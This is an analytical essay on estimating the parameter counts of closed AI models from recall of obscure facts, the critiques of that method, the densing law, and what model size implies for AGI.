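The strongest closed models can't go in the table, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their sizes. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on the Intelligence Index at the start of September were closed, and the best open model was three points behind the leader. The closed models might be much larger than Kimi, about the same size, or smaller.

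### Estimating a closed model's size from what it knows

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, estimates those sizes from the number of rare facts a model can recall. A model can't work out something like the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning, so a model that can give the year must have stored it.

Li assembled 1,400 questions, such as when an institution opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. He sorted them by difficulty using six models. The smallest had half a billion parameters, and the strongest was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. He put each question in the tier of the weakest model that could answer it, and those that none of them could answer in a seventh tier. A model's score is its average share of correct answers across the tiers.

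For 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score followed

score = 0.159 × log10 N + constant

where N is the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li found the point on this line that matched its score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.1 percent, which corresponds to about 0.9 trillion parameters. GPT-5.5 scored 11.5 points more. Since 11.5/15.9 is 0.72, its estimate is 10^0.72, or 5.3 times, as large.

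| Closed model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 83.4% | 5.3 trillion | 1.7 to 17.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.5% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
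| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

To measure the error, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest. The typical prediction was off by a factor of about 1.5, and 86 percent were within a factor of three. Some were much worse. The prediction was 490 billion parameters for a Nemotron model that has 70 billion, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. GLM-5.2, an open model that Li did not use to fit the line, was estimated at about a trillion parameters. Its real size is 753 billion, according to Willison (2026) in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

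The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is probably far too low. Recent versions of Claude Opus more often decline to answer when unsure, and the scoring treats a refusal like a wrong answer. Because the line is so shallow, a model that declined 5 percent of the questions despite knowing the answers would look half its real size. Conversely, a model trained unusually thoroughly on rare facts would look larger than it is.

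#### Three estimates for one model

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two serious problems. The original paper subtracted marks for wrong answers and stated that a tier's score could go below zero, but the code raised every negative score to zero. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess more. It also flattened the line relating score to size, so a given lead over the small models implied a larger difference in size. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, such as ones about researchers who share a name with someone else.

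Fixing both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a range of 0.3 to 8.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC did not believe that number either, and presented it as evidence that the method depends too much on arbitrary choices. Li agreed, and replied that the method could not yet reliably size closed models. He listed estimates for GPT-5.5 under several reasonable scoring rules, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. His revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 doubtful questions, which gives the 4.7 trillion in the table.

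Even the revised line is least reliable for the largest models, which matter most here, because very few of the models used to fit it have more than a trillion parameters. One commenter expected the method to underestimate new models increasingly, since developers gain little from training on very obscure facts. Still, no range in the table extends past 17 trillion parameters. If the method is right to within a factor of several, these closed models have far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. Claude Mythos is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters, which would be a thirtieth to a tenth of the synapse count, but Anthropic has not published its size.

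### How fast has the required size fallen?

In 2024 Xiao and colleagues proposed a "densing law" in a paper that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the following year. They defined a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its real size, where effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores. If a 5-billion-parameter model does as well as a 10-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 2. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Li uses a later figure of 3.5 months, which would mean that the number of parameters needed for a fixed score falls about elevenfold a year.

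That rate, one doubling every 3.5 months, can't have held for long on every test. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, the broad exam. A tenfold reduction in three years means that density doubled every 11 months. If it had doubled every 3.5 months, a model with 56 million parameters should now be able to match that score, and no model of that size comes close.

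Over a single year, however, newer scores fit the law well. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the best open model in the spring of 2025, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, scored 22 on the Intelligence Index of the time. A year later, Gemma 4 31B scored 32 on that index with its reasoning mode off. The size needed for a score of 22 had therefore fallen at least about 22-fold, or by half about every three months. This estimate uses two convenient models rather than a fitted trend, but both answered without a separate reasoning stage, so the drop isn't just due to the arrival of reasoning models.

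Sturb and LawrenceC are suspicious of the original law, objecting that Xiao and colleagues calibrated it with very small models of their own and left out some obvious confounding factors. They also question measuring progress per parameter when developers keep using more computation to train small models. That extra computation may be the main reason small models have become more capable. For estimating how small an AGI could be, though, the cause matters less than whether the trend covers all the abilities an AGI needs.

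### Skills shrink and rare facts don't

Li tested this by adding each model's release date to his analysis. If newer models stored facts more efficiently, they should know more than older ones of the same size. The densing law implies a gain of 1.29 percentage points a month on his questions. The measured gain was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the test, allowing for developer, model family and scoring rule, and the result held every time. They think this doesn't refute the densing law in general, because Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover factual recall.

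Li also collected the scores developers had reported on other tests. The table gives the average monthly gain in points for models of a fixed size.

| Test | Main content | Models | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU with more reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in dozens of subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
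| Li's questions | Obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

Models of a given size have improved fastest on the tests that depend most on reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, for example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent in January 2025. By April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B had reached 86 percent with a twenty-fifth of R1's parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026).

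The same article shows that a small model's abilities can be uneven. Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting on the Intelligence Index and beat it 55 to 46 on tasks that require using tools over many steps. But on AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions and subtracts marks for wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored −30. A negative score means that a model gave more wrong answers than right ones.

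Reasoning does little to close this gap. In 30 pairs of models that Li tested with and without reasoning, reasoning raised the score on obscure facts by 2.3 points on average and made no difference on the hardest questions. In mixture-of-experts models, the experts not used for a given token do seem to help. Total size explained 67 percent of the variation in these models' scores, while the number of parameters used per token explained 41 percent. Sturb and LawrenceC think that comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of these models use a similar number of parameters per token. When they compared the typical error in predicting a model's size, total parameters did only slightly better than parameters per token.

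However, hardly anyone knows these facts. The most obscure questions in Li's set concern researchers with 10 to 50 citations, whose work even most computer scientists couldn't name. A small model that fails these questions does no worse than most people would. People mostly lack the knowledge that is hardest to compress, so we can infer little from its size about how large a human-level system must be. The exception is professional knowledge that an expert must recall without looking it up, and none of these tests measures that separately.

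### Are small models only good at tests?

Benchmarks can overstate the abilities of small models. Developers choose training data with the popular tests in mind, and a model with little spare capacity may gain skill on tasks that resemble those tests while remaining weaker at everything else. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* warns more generally that AI is advancing faster than the tests and that doubts about their reliability are growing.

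Qwen3.8 27B can be compared with larger models on two sets of tests, because Artificial Analysis replaced its tests soon after the model came out. In August 2026 it scored 52 on the company's Intelligence Index, one point behind both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as Willison reported. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 or 1.7 trillion parameters, depending on the source, which is about 60 times as many as Qwen3.8 27B. On the harder tests that Artificial Analysis was using by November, Qwen3.8 27B scored 20, while GLM-5.3 scored 32 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.

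Differences in factual knowledge explain some of the new gap. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15 percent of the new index. Another 10 percent is HLE-Diamond, a set of very difficult exam questions, half of which test knowledge. Even if Kimi answered every knowledge question correctly and Qwen3.8 27B answered none, that would explain only 20 of the 26 points between them. At least six points must come from reasoning or long tasks, and the real number is probably much higher, because no model is that good or that bad at recall.

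This could mean that developers had tuned the small model to the old tests, or that those tests were too easy to show the benefits of extra parameters. The larger models had also changed, since GLM-5.3 is newer than GLM-5.2. Scores for all the August models on the new tests would settle part of the question. For now, parity on one set of tests is weak evidence that a 27-billion-parameter model can do whatever a trillion-parameter model can.

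Long tasks fall somewhere between reasoning and recall. Small models have improved quickly at using tools, as the comparison with GPT-5 showed, but they are well behind on the harder index, which consists largely of long tasks. A long task gives a model many chances to make a mistake it can't recover from. If a small model gets each step right 98 percent of the time and a large one 99.5 percent, they look almost equal on single steps, but over 100 steps that all have to go right, the small model would succeed 13 percent of the time and the large one 61 percent.

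### How far are the best models from the human bar?

The length of the tasks that models can complete is easier to interpret than these scores. Neither index uses human performance as its unit, so the scores don't show how a model compares with a person. Mozilla cites METR's measurements, which give Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 percent time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) of about 12 hours. From the same data, Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, which can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. An open model of the same date would therefore have a horizon of about seven hours. The leading open models of 2026 have roughly 0.5 to 3 trillion parameters, so a network of that size can apparently do most of a day's skilled work in about half of its attempts.

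METR's tasks are mainly in software, though, where a program can often check the result. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard, and an employer would expect much more from a person. A model that could not notice and repair its failures would finish a project of five such tasks in a row only about 3 percent of the time.

Li's paper is also a case study in AI research work. He told Sturb and LawrenceC that his AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code had generated the paper, the code, the data and the website in about four days. His critics called the central idea a real contribution. But the text contradicted the code, the code silently counted network failures as refusals, and nobody had caught the scoring error, which inflated the main result several times over. Sturb and LawrenceC also used AI agents, and each spent 8 to 10 hours on work that they thought would have taken 15 to 20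 with older tools. Much of that time went to checking the agents' output. One project can't show what AI research is like in general, but here the agents were much better at producing results than at noticing wrong ones.

Learning on the job is a larger gap. The writer and interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that the main obstacle to models replacing office workers was their inability to improve with practice. Longer inputs and files of notes are only a partial substitute. Most of the large models in the table can take in a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words of English. At 250 words a minute, that is 50 hours of reading, compared with about 2,000 hours in a working year. Notes can condense the rest of the year's experience, but a skill such as knowing when a client is about to lose patience is hard to write down.

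Some definitions of AGI include physical skill. The one used here covers only cognitive work, so it includes the thinking involved in plumbing and surgery but not the manual work. Early evidence suggests that physical skill doesn't require enormous networks. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence built a system called π0.5 around a model with about 3 billion parameters, and it could tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. But it made many mistakes and was far less dexterous than a person, so nobody knows yet how large a model a fully capable robot would need.

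### What follows about size?

What the table implies about AGI depends on which models, if any, count as AGI. If Kimi K3.1 Pro already qualifies, then 2.8 trillion parameters are enough. If only the best closed models qualify, there are no published sizes to use, and Li's ranges don't cover OpenAI's GPT-6 models, one of which ranked second on the Intelligence Index in November 2026. If nothing qualifies yet, we can still ask whether more parameters seem likely to supply the missing abilities.

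Better training and longer reasoning evidently contributed more than size to the recent progress of open models. Between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the best score by an open model on the Intelligence Index rose from 22 to 54. The top three open models in 2026 had between 1 trillion and about 1.6 trillion parameters, only 1.5 to 2.4 times as many as the leader a year earlier.

Models of every size also fail to learn on the job. The 7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon and the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi both keep the same weights from one task to the next, despite a 400-fold difference in size. Learning on the job might still require many spare parameters, as it may in a brain. Reliability on long tasks is the better argument for larger models, since Kimi, the largest open model, leads on the harder index by a wide margin. But Kimi is also one of the newest models, so its lead alone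 doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from size.
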